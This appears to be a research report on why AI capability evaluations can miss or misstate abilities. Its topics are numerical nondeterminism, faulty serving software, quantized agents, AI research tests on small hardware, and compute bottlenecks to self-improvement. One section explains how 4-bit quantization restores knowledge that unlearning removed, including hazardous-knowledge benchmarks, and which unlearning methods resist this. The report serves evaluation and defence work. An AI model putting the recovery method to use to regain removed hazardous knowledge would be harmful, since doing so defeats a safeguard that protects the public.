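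Fu and colleagues argue that rounding also noticeably affects sampled text, mainly at tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. When only two tokens compete, a shift of Δ changes a token's probability P by about P(1 − P)Δ. If Δ is 0.063, a 50 percent token moves by 1.6 percentage points and a 99 percent token by 0.06. The text may well differ as a result, but sampled text varies between runs anyway, and the shift leaves a 50 percent token close to 50 percent.

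An evaluator who takes one greedy answer per task can still miss an ability by chance. Sampling several answers makes this much less likely. Repeating a greedy run on a perfectly repeatable system would not help, because it would produce the same answer every time.

For the same reason, a spread of zero in FP32 does not make the score accurate. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed only the date in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a user's question. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, one model's accuracy differed by 14 points between the best and worst dates of the year, and no date was consistently better across models. A date change can also look like a hardware effect. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests past midnight, the new date caused up to 37.6 percent of prompts to appear to diverge between GPUs.

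These hardware comparisons used models with at most 12 billion parameters, and none tested long agent runs. Rounding may still explain why Bjarnason and colleagues saw agents' runs diverge even when the models always chose the most likely token.

### Faulty serving software

Faults in the software that serves a model can systematically lower its scores. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. The company serves its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

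The first fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long contexts, which gave worse answers. It affected 0.8 percent of requests at first, but rose to 16 percent in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. On Bedrock the peak was 0.18 percent, so two evaluators testing Sonnet 4 in that hour could have gotten different scores depending on where they bought access.

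The other two faults occurred only on TPUs in Anthropic's own service. One was a configuration error that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. The other began with rounding differences between steps that used 16-bit numbers and steps that used 32-bit numbers. These steps could rank different tokens as most likely, and the software sometimes dropped the most likely token altogether. Anthropic rewrote the code to fix this and removed an older workaround, which exposed a separate bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. For certain batch sizes, the search for the most likely tokens then returned completely wrong results.

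More attempts would not correct a fault like this if they all went through the affected servers. Running the same test through a second provider might reveal it. Evaluators can also try to reproduce a known score, as CAISI did with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but small faults are hard to detect this way. If each question takes one request, a fault in 0.8 percent of requests can lower the score by at most 0.8 points, which is within ordinary variation. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

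Agents are more exposed because they make many requests. If 0.8 percent of requests went to the wrong server, independently of one another, a third of runs with 50 requests would be affected. In this case, a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to stay there, so fewer runs would have been affected, but more severely.

A provider may also deliberately serve a cheaper version of a model that runs at lower numerical precision. Fu and colleagues point to research on detecting such substitutions from the model's outputs. Möller and colleagues showed that people can alter image classifiers to behave differently on chosen chips.

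### What repeatable answers cost

If the chip and software stay the same, engineers can remove the effect of other users' requests by using the same order of addition for every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab did this by rewriting the GPU programs for the three operations in a model that involve long sums. A summary of that work, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers before the change and one after it. According to Cooper and colleagues, the change slowed matrix multiplication by about 20 percent. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the method into SGLang, a program for serving models. The method does not make different GPU models produce the same results.

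Calculating in FP32 makes disagreements between GPUs rare, but Yuan and colleagues say it doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the parameters in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation, which takes 34 percent less memory than full FP32. The chip still determines the order of addition, and Cooper and colleagues found that up to 0.51 percent of answers differed between GPUs when they tested LayerCast.

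Cooper and colleagues' own method, ReproFuse, also calculates in 32 bits but fixes the order of addition on every GPU. The three GPUs showed no differences in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and a single answer differed in the other. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, mainly because the chip reads the parameters from memory in their 16-bit form. However, it cannot use the GPUs' fastest multiplication circuits, whose rounding varies between generations. This slows the H100 so much that the cheaper L40S often ran the method faster. The tests covered only NVIDIA GPUs, and agreement between chips from different makers remains an open problem.

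Cooper and colleagues describe two other methods from 2026 that make different trade-offs. LLM-42 generates text at normal speed, periodically checks it against a repeatable calculation and goes back if the two disagree, but it works only within one type of GPU. Hawkeye reproduces a GPU's exact arithmetic on an ordinary processor, but about ten times more slowly.

Switching from LayerCast to ReproFuse left accuracy almost unchanged, with identical scores for one model and differences of one or two problems per benchmark for another. An evaluator looking for hidden abilities would therefore do better to use the extra computation for more sampled attempts. Repeatable arithmetic is more useful for checking providers. At present, two honest providers with different chips will often produce different answers to the same prompt when the answers are long, so a mismatch is weak evidence of a problem.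 If all chips produced the same tokens, even one unexpected token would be evidence of a fault or a substituted model.

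## Can compressing a model to fit smaller hardware hide or restore a capability?

Quantization deliberately rounds a model's parameters, far more coarsely than a chip rounds its sums. People do it because a model stored at 4 bits per parameter needs about a quarter of the memory it needs at 16. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may therefore run a different version from the one an evaluator tested. The compressed version can be worse at a task, but in some cases it can do things the full version cannot.

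### How quantization works

The simplest method is to round each parameter to the nearest available level. The software takes a small group of parameters, often 32 or 128, and finds the largest absolute value among them. For N bits, it then calculates

step = largest absolute value ÷ 2^(N − 1)

Quantization divides each parameter in a group by a shared step size, rounds the result to a whole number, and stores that number. The step size is stored once for the whole group. When the model runs, the chip multiplies each whole number by the step size to approximately recover the original parameter.

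Suppose the largest value in a group is 0.8. At 4 bits the step is 0.8 ÷ 8 = 0.1, so the software stores a parameter of 0.312 as 3 and the model uses 0.3. At 8 bits the step is 0.8 ÷ 128 = 0.00625, so the software stores the same parameter as 50 and the model uses 0.3125. The error is 0.012 at 4 bits and 0.0005 at 8 bits.

Two widely used methods, GPTQ and AWQ, refine this by running sample text through the model and choosing the rounding that changes its calculations least.

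A compressed model contains the same errors on every attempt, so averaging over many attempts does not remove their effect, although it mostly removes the effect of rounding errors in a chip's arithmetic.

### Tool-using agents with a flat score

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions of six open-weight models from the Gemma and Qwen families. The models acted as customer-service agents in τ²-bench, where they talked to a simulated customer and used tools to look up and change records. The same uncompressed model always played the customer, so only the agent changed. Four models did both retail and telecoms tasks and two did only telecoms, which gives ten comparisons with about 456 conversations per version.

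After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the ten final scores changed significantly between 16 and 4 bits. But the rate of the most common tool error rose significantly in two of them. The larger rise was for Gemma-4-31B on the telecoms tasks:

| Gemma-4-31B, telecoms | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Calls to tools the agent does not have | 19.5% | 38.3% |
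| Failed calls per conversation | 1.45 | 3.64 |
| Conversations that used up the error limit | 5 | 46 |
| Recovery after at least one failed call | 55% | 55% |

The score hardly moved because the benchmark ends a conversation only after ten failed calls, which usually gave the agent enough attempts to correct itself. Jang and colleagues calculated from the logs that under stricter limits the gap between the two versions would grow from 1.3 points with ten errors allowed to 7.5 with five and 16.7 with two. They did not rerun the test, and an agent that knew it was allowed only two errors might behave more carefully. Still, a test with generous retries could overestimate a compressed model on tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, such as a break-in that a few failed logins would expose.

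Compression produced more of the same errors and almost no new kinds. Nearly all the wrong calls were to tools that belong to the customer, such as the one that switches a phone to airplane mode. Only 3 of the 4-bit agent's 1,646 wrong calls were to a tool that the 16-bit agent had never wrongly called. Jang and colleagues' explanation is that compression flips the choice only where the model was already almost undecided between the right tool and a wrong one. A chip's rounding errors also change a model's answers through such near-ties.

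The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the researchers did not record the token probabilities. The explanation fits the results for Qwen-3.6-27B, which made this error in only 0.38 percent of calls at 16 bits and 0.47 percent at 4 bits. But compression does not always do much damage to a model with a high error rate at 16 bits. A second Gemma model's error rate rose only from 19.3 to 23.1 percent, which was not a significant change.

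A better prompt removed most of the damage that compression did to Gemma-4-31B. Whenever a call failed, the scaffold added an instruction to diagnose the error and a list of the agent's tools. Wrong calls by the 4-bit version fell from 38.3 to 2.9 percent, and its score rose to 71.3 percent, above the 66.7 percent the 16-bit version scored without the prompt. An evaluator who tested the compressed model with the ordinary scaffold would have underestimated it.

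At 8 bits, no model's score fell significantly. The flat scores at 4 bits are only limited evidence of no change, because the data don't rule out a change of more than 7.5 points in three of the ten comparisons.

### Coding agents that solve problems differently

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, has a similar limitation. It tested four open-weight models on 115 competition programming problems, three times each. The agents could run their code up to five times per problem before submitting it. The table shows the share of attempts that passed all the official tests.

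| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits, AWQ | 4 bits, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.8% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 13.9% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Devstral-Small (24B) | 4.6% | 6.1% | 5.5% |

Mehboob and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy, but with so few successes, only a large loss could have been significant. The 32-billion-parameter model lost more than a fifth of its successes under both methods, and its loss under AWQ narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051) when the researchers treated each problem as one unit. All three Qwen models also did worse under both methods. These results share problems and baselines, so they are not independent, but they make a small real loss more plausible than the significance tests suggest.

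The researchers say that earlier studies of single answers found that compression generally preserves reasoning, but that losses are larger in smaller models and on harder tasks. In their own tests, the largest model had the largest drop, so size alone does not reliably predict which agents compression will harm.

The change in how the agents worked was clearer. At 16 bits, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded on 27 attempts, 17 without running any code and 10 after running some. After compression with AWQ, it succeeded on 25, all after running code. This doesn't prove that the compressed model had lost the ability to solve problems in one go, because it may have run code on problems it could have solved without it. Still, a scaffold that allowed fewer code runs might have produced a much larger gap between the two versions' totals.

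Devstral changed in the opposite direction, making a valid tool call on 8.7 percent of problems at 16 bits and 1.2 percent under GPTQ. Most of its tool calls had the wrong format even before compression, so its scores reflect a poor match with the scaffold as well as its programming ability.

### Longer runs under a fixed limit

The compressed agents often needed more steps to reach a similar result. Gemma-4-31B made 29 percent more tool calls per conversation at 4 bits, and the small Qwen coder solved problems only after running code. Under a fixed token cap, a compressed agent can therefore fail a task it could otherwise finish. If the original agent needs 800,000 tokens for a task and the compressed one needs 29 percent more, the compressed agent needs 1.03 million and fails under a cap of 1 million. A reasoning model that wrote longer answers after compression would be at the same disadvantage.

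To check whether compression has removed an ability, an evaluator can plot capability against token use for the original and compressed models. If the compressed model's curve rises later but reaches the same plateau, the model still has the ability but needs more tokens to use it. If its plateau is lower, more tokens will not restore the original performance.

With a time limit, compression can help instead. Compressing a model from 8 bits to 4 bits halves the data that an H200 has to read for each token, so its maximum speed for one user of Llama 3.1 70B rises from 69 to about 137 tokens per second. An agent that needs 29 percent more tokens but writes them twice as fast would finish earlier. The compressed model could therefore do worse than the original under a token limit and better under a time limit.

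### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Unlearning trains a model to lose chosen knowledge, such as the text of a copyrighted book or information that could help someone build a weapon. It is much cheaper than training a new model without that material. Most methods minimise a combination of two losses:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss penalises the model for performing well on the chosen material, the retain loss penalises it for getting worse at other things, and α sets the balance between the two.

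*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six versions of two common unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. The researchers measured whether a model could continue passages word for word and answer questions about the content. With methods that also protected the model's other knowledge, models retained an average of 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after 4-bit compression.

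The next table shows how one of these methods did on questions about the news articles. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely a model's answer matches the wording of the correct one.

| Version of the model | Articles to forget | Articles to retain |
|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Original, 4 bits | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Unlearned, full precision | 27.1 | 23.1 |
| Unlearned, 8 bits | 29.0 | 24.5 |
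| Unlearned, 4 bits | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| Never trained on the articles to forget, 4 bits | 36.0 | 46.5 |

A model that never saw the articles to be forgotten still scores 36.0 on them, so a score above zero does not prove that a model remembers them. But at 4 bits the unlearned model scores 50.9, about 80 percent of the way from that baseline to the compressed original. Compression also doubles its score on the articles it was supposed to retain, because unlearning had damaged that knowledge too. GPTQ and AWQ give almost the same results as plain rounding, with scores of 49.3 and 49.8 on the articles to be forgotten.

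The average of 83 percent probably overstates the recovery, because it seems to use the compressed original model as its baseline. In one example from the novels, Zhang and colleagues put the recovered knowledge at about 89 percent. The unlearned model scored 75.6 after compression, which is 89 percent of the original model's score after compression but 76 percent of its score before compression. Measured against the uncompressed original models, the unlearned models' scores in the main results still rise sharply, from an average of about 23 percent before compression to 62 percent after.

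### Why rounding can undo unlearning

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to how little unlearning changes the model's parameters. Suppose unlearning moves a parameter in the group from the earlier example from 0.312 to 0.322. At 4 bits, where the step is 0.1, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, where the step is 0.00625, they round to 0.3125 and 0.325, so the change remains. This fits the finding that knowledge returned at 4 bits but hardly at all at 8.

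Developers keep the changes small to avoid damaging the rest of the model. The learning rate sets the size of each training update. Common unlearning benchmarks use rates of 0.00001 or less, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a peak rate of 0.0003. If most parameters round to the same values as before unlearning, the compressed unlearned model should be nearly identical to the compressed original. The results in the table are consistent with this, since the two models' scores differ by less than four points in both columns.

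However, some small changes survive. A parameter that moves from 0.345 to 0.355 crosses the boundary at 0.35, so its rounded value jumps from 0.3 to 0.4. If parameters are spread evenly between the levels, a shift of 0.01 moves about one in ten across a boundary, and each of those parameters jumps ten times as far as it moved in training, so the average shift is the same as before compression. The rounding argument explains why most parameters return to their old values, but it doesn't fully explain why these larger jumps fail to preserve the unlearning.

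Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, offer another explanation. They treat compression as a small disturbance ΔW to the parameters W and approximate its effect on the loss L as

L(W + ΔW) ≈ L(W) + g·ΔW + ½ ΔWᵀHΔW

where g is the slope of the loss at W and H its curvature. When both are small, rounding changes little. In their plots for the news articles, the forget loss rises steeply in every direction around the unlearned model, while the retain loss is much flatter. Forgetting then works only within a narrow range of parameter values, and the rounding error can push the model out of it.

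This could explain why forgetting is more fragile than other abilities. But the plots show only two random directions among billions. Compression also improved the model's retained knowledge, which a random change to its weights would not normally do. This is better evidence for Zhang and colleagues' view that compression moves the model back towards the original.

### Unlearning methods that survive compression

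Three papers from 2026 report much less recovery, using methods that concentrate the changes or make them less sensitive to rounding. *KUDA*, by Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), is the most relevant to dangerous capabilities. Their method finds the layers that contribute most to recalling facts, then changes parameters in a few of them so that the model's internal response to the targeted material moves away from the original. They tested it on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity, where guessing scores 25 percent.

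| Model | Original | Unlearned, 16 bits | Unlearned, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 51.6% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8% | 26.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.5% | 27.1% | 25.6% |

None of the three models regained the knowledge. Compression could have hidden a recovery by damaging a model's general abilities. This is unlikely for Qwen3-8B, whose score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell only from 68.9 to 65.1 percent. It is more plausible for Llama-3.1-8B, whose score fell from 60.6 to 52.9 percent.

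Fang and colleagues report results after compression only for their own method, KUDA, so their WMDP scores don't show whether a standard method would have failed on hazardous knowledge. Their results on the Harry Potter novels can be roughly compared with Zhang and colleagues' results. After compression, the word-for-word score was 1.6 with KUDA and between 17.9 and 75.6 with the four standard methods that protect other knowledge.

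In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues froze the model's original parameters and trained small added matrices instead. This allowed a learning rate at least ten times the usual one, so the changes were more likely to survive rounding. They merged the matrices into the model before compressing it. In their best case, on the novels, both memory scores were zero at full precision and at most 0.14 at 4 bits.

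The original problem may not be general, judging by the comparison models. Abitante and colleagues also ran the standard methods on the same two collections of text, and the resulting models showed almost no recovery either. Some had barely unlearned anything, so compression had little to restore. On the news articles, one model scored 63.7 before unlearning and 63.1 after. But two standard methods removed all word-for-word recall of the novels, and recall stayed at zero after compression, whereas Zhang and colleagues had seen scores of 17.9 and 75.6 with the same two methods. The outcome evidently depends on the settings of the unlearning run as well as on the method.

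Wang and colleagues reduced the recovery by rounding the most sensitive parameters during unlearning and updating only the layers that matter most for forgetting. Their method lowered the compressed model's score on the articles to forget from 50.9 to 33.0, which is above the 27.1 at full precision but below the 36.0 of a compressed model that never saw the articles. Word-for-word recall was still slightly higher, at 22.2, than the 18.5 of the model that never saw them.

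### How much memorised text compression destroys

Compression can bring back unlearned text only if that text would have survived compression in the original model. *Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) measured this survival in Pythia models that had not undergone unlearning. Each model has a public list of passages it memorised from its training data. Sasi gave each model the first 32 tokens of such passages and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. Sasi also used the increase in perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts ordinary text, to estimate the loss of general ability.

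| Model size (parameters) | Memorised passages kept at 4 bits | General ability kept at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 39% | 71% |
| 410 million | 27% | 58% |
| 1 billion | 72% | 96% |

All three models lost memorised text faster than general ability, but the largest could still reproduce most of its memorised passages. At 8 bits, every model kept at least 97 percent of its passages.

Sasi concludes that more memorised text survives compression in larger models. Results from three model sizes are little evidence for this trend, particularly since the middle-sized model kept the least. The largest is also far smaller than the models people commonly use.

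Zhang and colleagues' results for their models before unlearning only partly support the main pattern. On the news articles, 4-bit compression cut the word-for-word score by 41 percent and the score on retained knowledge by 13 percent. On the novels, it cut the word-for-word score by 15 percent and the retained-knowledge score by 25 percent. Compression does not always reduce exact recall the most, and an evaluator can't infer from a general benchmark how much exact recall remains.

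### Which version to test

A full-precision score can underestimate the most an open-weight model can do, or overestimate what the version people run can do. Underestimating matters most when a developer relies on unlearning as a safeguard. Zhang and colleagues' unlearned models and Fang and colleagues' both appeared to have forgotten at full precision, and only compression revealed the difference. A user can compress a model with standard software, without special data or further training, so an evaluator should test at least one 4-bit version before accepting that the knowledge is gone.

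A developer can also test the model from before unlearning. In Zhang and colleagues' results, no compressed unlearned model retained more of the targeted texts than the uncompressed original, so the original's score was an upper bound on theirs.

If a model has not undergone unlearning, a full-precision test is better for estimating the most it can do, since none of the compressed agents did significantly better at 4 bits with the same scaffold. To estimate what users of the compressed version would achieve, an evaluator also has to record failed calls and token use, because the final score may not reflect either.

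None of these experiments went below 4 bits, and the largest model had 35 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is more than 40 times that size, and its standard release is already compressed, with most parameters stored at 4 bits. Fitting it on much smaller machines would require rounding to fewer than 4 bits.

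## Do research tests run on a few GPUs show what a model could do with many?

AI developers test whether their models could automate AI research, because a model that could might speed up the development of its successors. These tests usually give an agent one or a few GPUs for several hours. A developer's own researchers have far more GPUs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 percent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

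A test on a small machine could underestimate the research a model would do with a large cluster and still overestimate how much the model would speed up the developer's progress.

### What a small test leaves out

In a typical task, the evaluator sets the goal and the scoring in advance. The agent changes some code, runs it, reads the score and tries again. This measures how well the agent writes and debugs code and chooses the next small experiment. It provides little evidence about whether the agent can choose a large experiment, where a mistake may tie up thousands of GPUs.

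Some results also hold only at a certain scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes the rule's error partly to the small models it was based on. The corrected 2022 rule, Chinchilla scaling, is about as efficient as the original at the scales Kaplan's team tested and more efficient at larger ones. An agent that worked only with small models could make the same mistake and still get a good score.

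Finally, researchers at a developer have to wait for compute. If a share w of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments, and an agent does the rest s times as fast, then

speedup of the project = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If experiments take up half of a project's time and an agent does the rest of the work 50 times as fast, the whole project finishes only 1.96 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. In a benchmark with quick experiments, they take up almost none of the time, so the measured speedup is near the full factor of 50. This calculation assumes that the agent needs as many experiments as a person would. Economists disagree about whether better research labour could reduce that number.

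### The first benchmarks

OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The researchers gave agents 24 hours per competition on a machine with one A10, a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, and counted how often an agent's result would have earned a medal against the human competitors. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o without a GPU and with two.

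| Hardware | Attempts that earned a medal (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| No GPU | 9.1% ± 1.0 |
| One A10 | 8.7% ± 0.5 |
| Two A10s | 10.2% ± 2.0 |

The scores are practically the same, but GPUs may still matter for these competitions. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the runs with two GPUs and found no attempt to use the second one. Agents also ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, which ended their runs early. The comparison mainly shows that a 2024 model failed to use extra hardware. The model did benefit from more time, winning medals in 11.8 percent of competitions after 100 hours.

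Later teams ran MLE-bench on other machines. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) used two RTX 4090 GPUs per agent and took competing agents' scores from published results instead of rerunning those agents. *DataMaster* (2026) used 22 of the competitions, with four tasks sharing one H20 GPU. If newer agents make better use of their GPUs than GPT-4o did, hardware accounts for part of the differences between published scores.

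METR's RE-Bench, also from 2024, compared agents with human experts on seven research-engineering tasks that needed no more than one server's worth of H100 GPUs. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. Models have since improved so much that these ratios are out of date, but any comparison with humans still depends on the time allowed.

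In *PaperBench* (2025), agents had to reproduce published AI research from scratch. Each had one A10 GPU, internet access and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's online services, so it could pay for computation beyond that GPU. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) limited its agents to one hour because PaperBench had found little improvement after that. It also used a cheaper variant of PaperBench in which the evaluator grades the code without running it. This prevents hardware from affecting the score, but it also means the score doesn't show whether the experiments work.

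### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about 3 times for Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

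Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, has newer results for this task and several others. A kernel is a small program that carries out one calculation on a chip.

| Task | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Human effort for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | 50.7× | 69.6× | 68.5× | 4× in 4–8 hours |
| Training code, already optimised | – | 8.4× | 14.2× | 4× in 4–8 hours |
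| Kernel | 372× | 431× | 449× | 300× in 40 hours |
| New compiler, complex tests passed | 70.4% | 85.3% | 80.9% | 90% in 40 hours |

Anthropic warns that the speedup on the training code depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be taken as a real-world training speedup. The second row supports this, since Opus 5's speedup fell from 68.5x to 14.2x when the starting code was already optimised. This harder version also showed a difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, which had looked equal on the easier one.

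METR started from even better code. According to The Decoder, it gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Volunteers had already made that training many times faster, and the agents made only small gains. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that a 1 percent speedup there takes a human about 16 hours. At that rate, a fourfold speedup would take about 2,200 hours, compared with four to eight hours on Anthropic's starting code. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a common view that agents find only the easy improvements. If that view is right, a speedup by a factor of 52 largely measures how many easy improvements the starting code still had.

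Neither Anthropic's essay nor the AI research section of the Opus 5 card names the chip that ran the training code or reports a run of the optimised code on a different one. How much of the speedup would carry over to another chip depends on how the code was optimised. Removing unnecessary calculations should help on almost any chip, but fitting the work to one chip's cores and memory may not help on another. The fastest settings often differ between GPUs, as in the earlier comparison of three NVIDIA chips. The chip's peak speed also limits the possible speedup, so a kernel that already runs at half of that speed can become at most twice as fast.

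A standard test can also underestimate a model for reasons other than hardware. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance on one of the automated tasks.

Anthropic originally used these tasks to rule out dangerous research ability, reasoning that a model that failed them could not greatly accelerate AI development. Opus 5 passes the human thresholds on all but two, so the tasks can no longer rule out that ability. Anthropic now relies mainly on its staff's experience with the model and on internal measures of its own progress, which it publishes only in part. By those measures, AI has not yet doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress for a sustained period, although the same models speed up the training code almost seventyfold.

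Other evidence suggests that success on these tasks does not extend to all research work. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the system cards for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as showing that models generally beat humans given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging. The Opus 5 card describes a larger biology trial that gave a model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another, because it got stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few to rank the models, but this weakness had barely shown up on small tasks.

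### Can research labour replace compute?

Suppose a developer could run thousands of capable AI researchers but could not buy more chips for their experiments. Progress would then depend on how well labour can replace compute. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for research effort F with research compute K and labour L:

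F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute. If K, L and F all start at 1 and γ is one half, more labour with the same compute raises research effort as follows:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |

More labour can raise research effort only up to a limit when σ is below 1, but without limit when σ is above 1. Labour could replace compute if researchers designed experiments more carefully, or ran small ones to decide which large ones to run. The opposing argument is that researchers eventually have to test an idea at full scale.

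Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that firms choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute. If so, the easier it is to substitute compute for staff, the more steeply compute per employee should rise as compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. This gave a σ of 2.58.

Their second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments run near the size of the firm's largest models. Compute became cheaper, but frontier models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate from this model was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra experiments.

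Both estimates use only 27 observations and a rough assumption about research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report of OpenAI's spending in 2024, which put research compute at a third of training compute, and applied this ratio to every firm and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year, with different definitions, that puts compute for experiments at nine times the compute for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio were constant, but it could if the true ratio changed.

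The assumption is an especially serious problem for the second model. Its regression holds training compute fixed, and research compute is always a third of training compute, so only the number of employees can vary within each firm. The −0.10 therefore reflects how firms hired and provides almost no evidence about how they used experiments.

Theory cannot show what a model could do with many GPUs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives conditions under which AI labour could replace human labour in AI research, but its model omits limits on experimental compute.

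If the first estimate is right, a small test underestimates what the model could do, because a developer could run many copies of the agent and get much more research out of the same chips. If the second is right, the test overestimates how much the model would accelerate research, because it gives the agent enough compute for every experiment its task needs, and a developer could not do that for thousands of agents working on frontier models. The test might still underestimate what one agent could achieve with a large cluster.

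The second model also assumes that AI learns no more from a small experiment than people do. Suppose people can predict the result of a full-scale run from a run a hundredth of the size. If an agent could do so from a run a thousandth of the size, it could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips.

### Gains that depend on scale

*When AI builds itself* describes a small-scale project in which Claude agents researched how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

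Gundlach and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress has depended on scale. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from small models one at a time, they found that most had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Even including improvements they had not tested themselves, the researchers could account for a total reduction of less than a factor of 100 at small scale.

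The largest gain came from the transformer, the design behind current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the researchers' experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. When they extrapolated to 2023 along the trend in notable models' training compute, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling together accounted for 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had attributed about 20 percent of total gains to the transformer, but noted that this could be too low if the design also made it easier to use more compute.

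On this view, a small test undervalues an invention whose benefit grows with scale. An agent that invented the transformer on one GPU might get credit for only an eightfold gain. A small test can also give too high an estimate if evaluators use many small speedups to forecast overall progress, because such improvements made up only a minor part of past progress. Their gains also overlap, and one set of changes that should have given a combined gain of 21.7 times gave 7.9 times.

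The weak point is the extrapolation. The models had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the reconstruction reaches a factor of 3,360, which leaves more than a sixfold gain unexplained. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless say the study shows conclusively that past progress favoured large scales. They illustrate what this could mean with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer has more compute. However, the same paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because their compute kept growing. If compute stopped growing, people or agents might look for different methods, and the historical record would understate what they could find on fixed hardware.

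### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, calculate when AI progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers or training compute. The condition is

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

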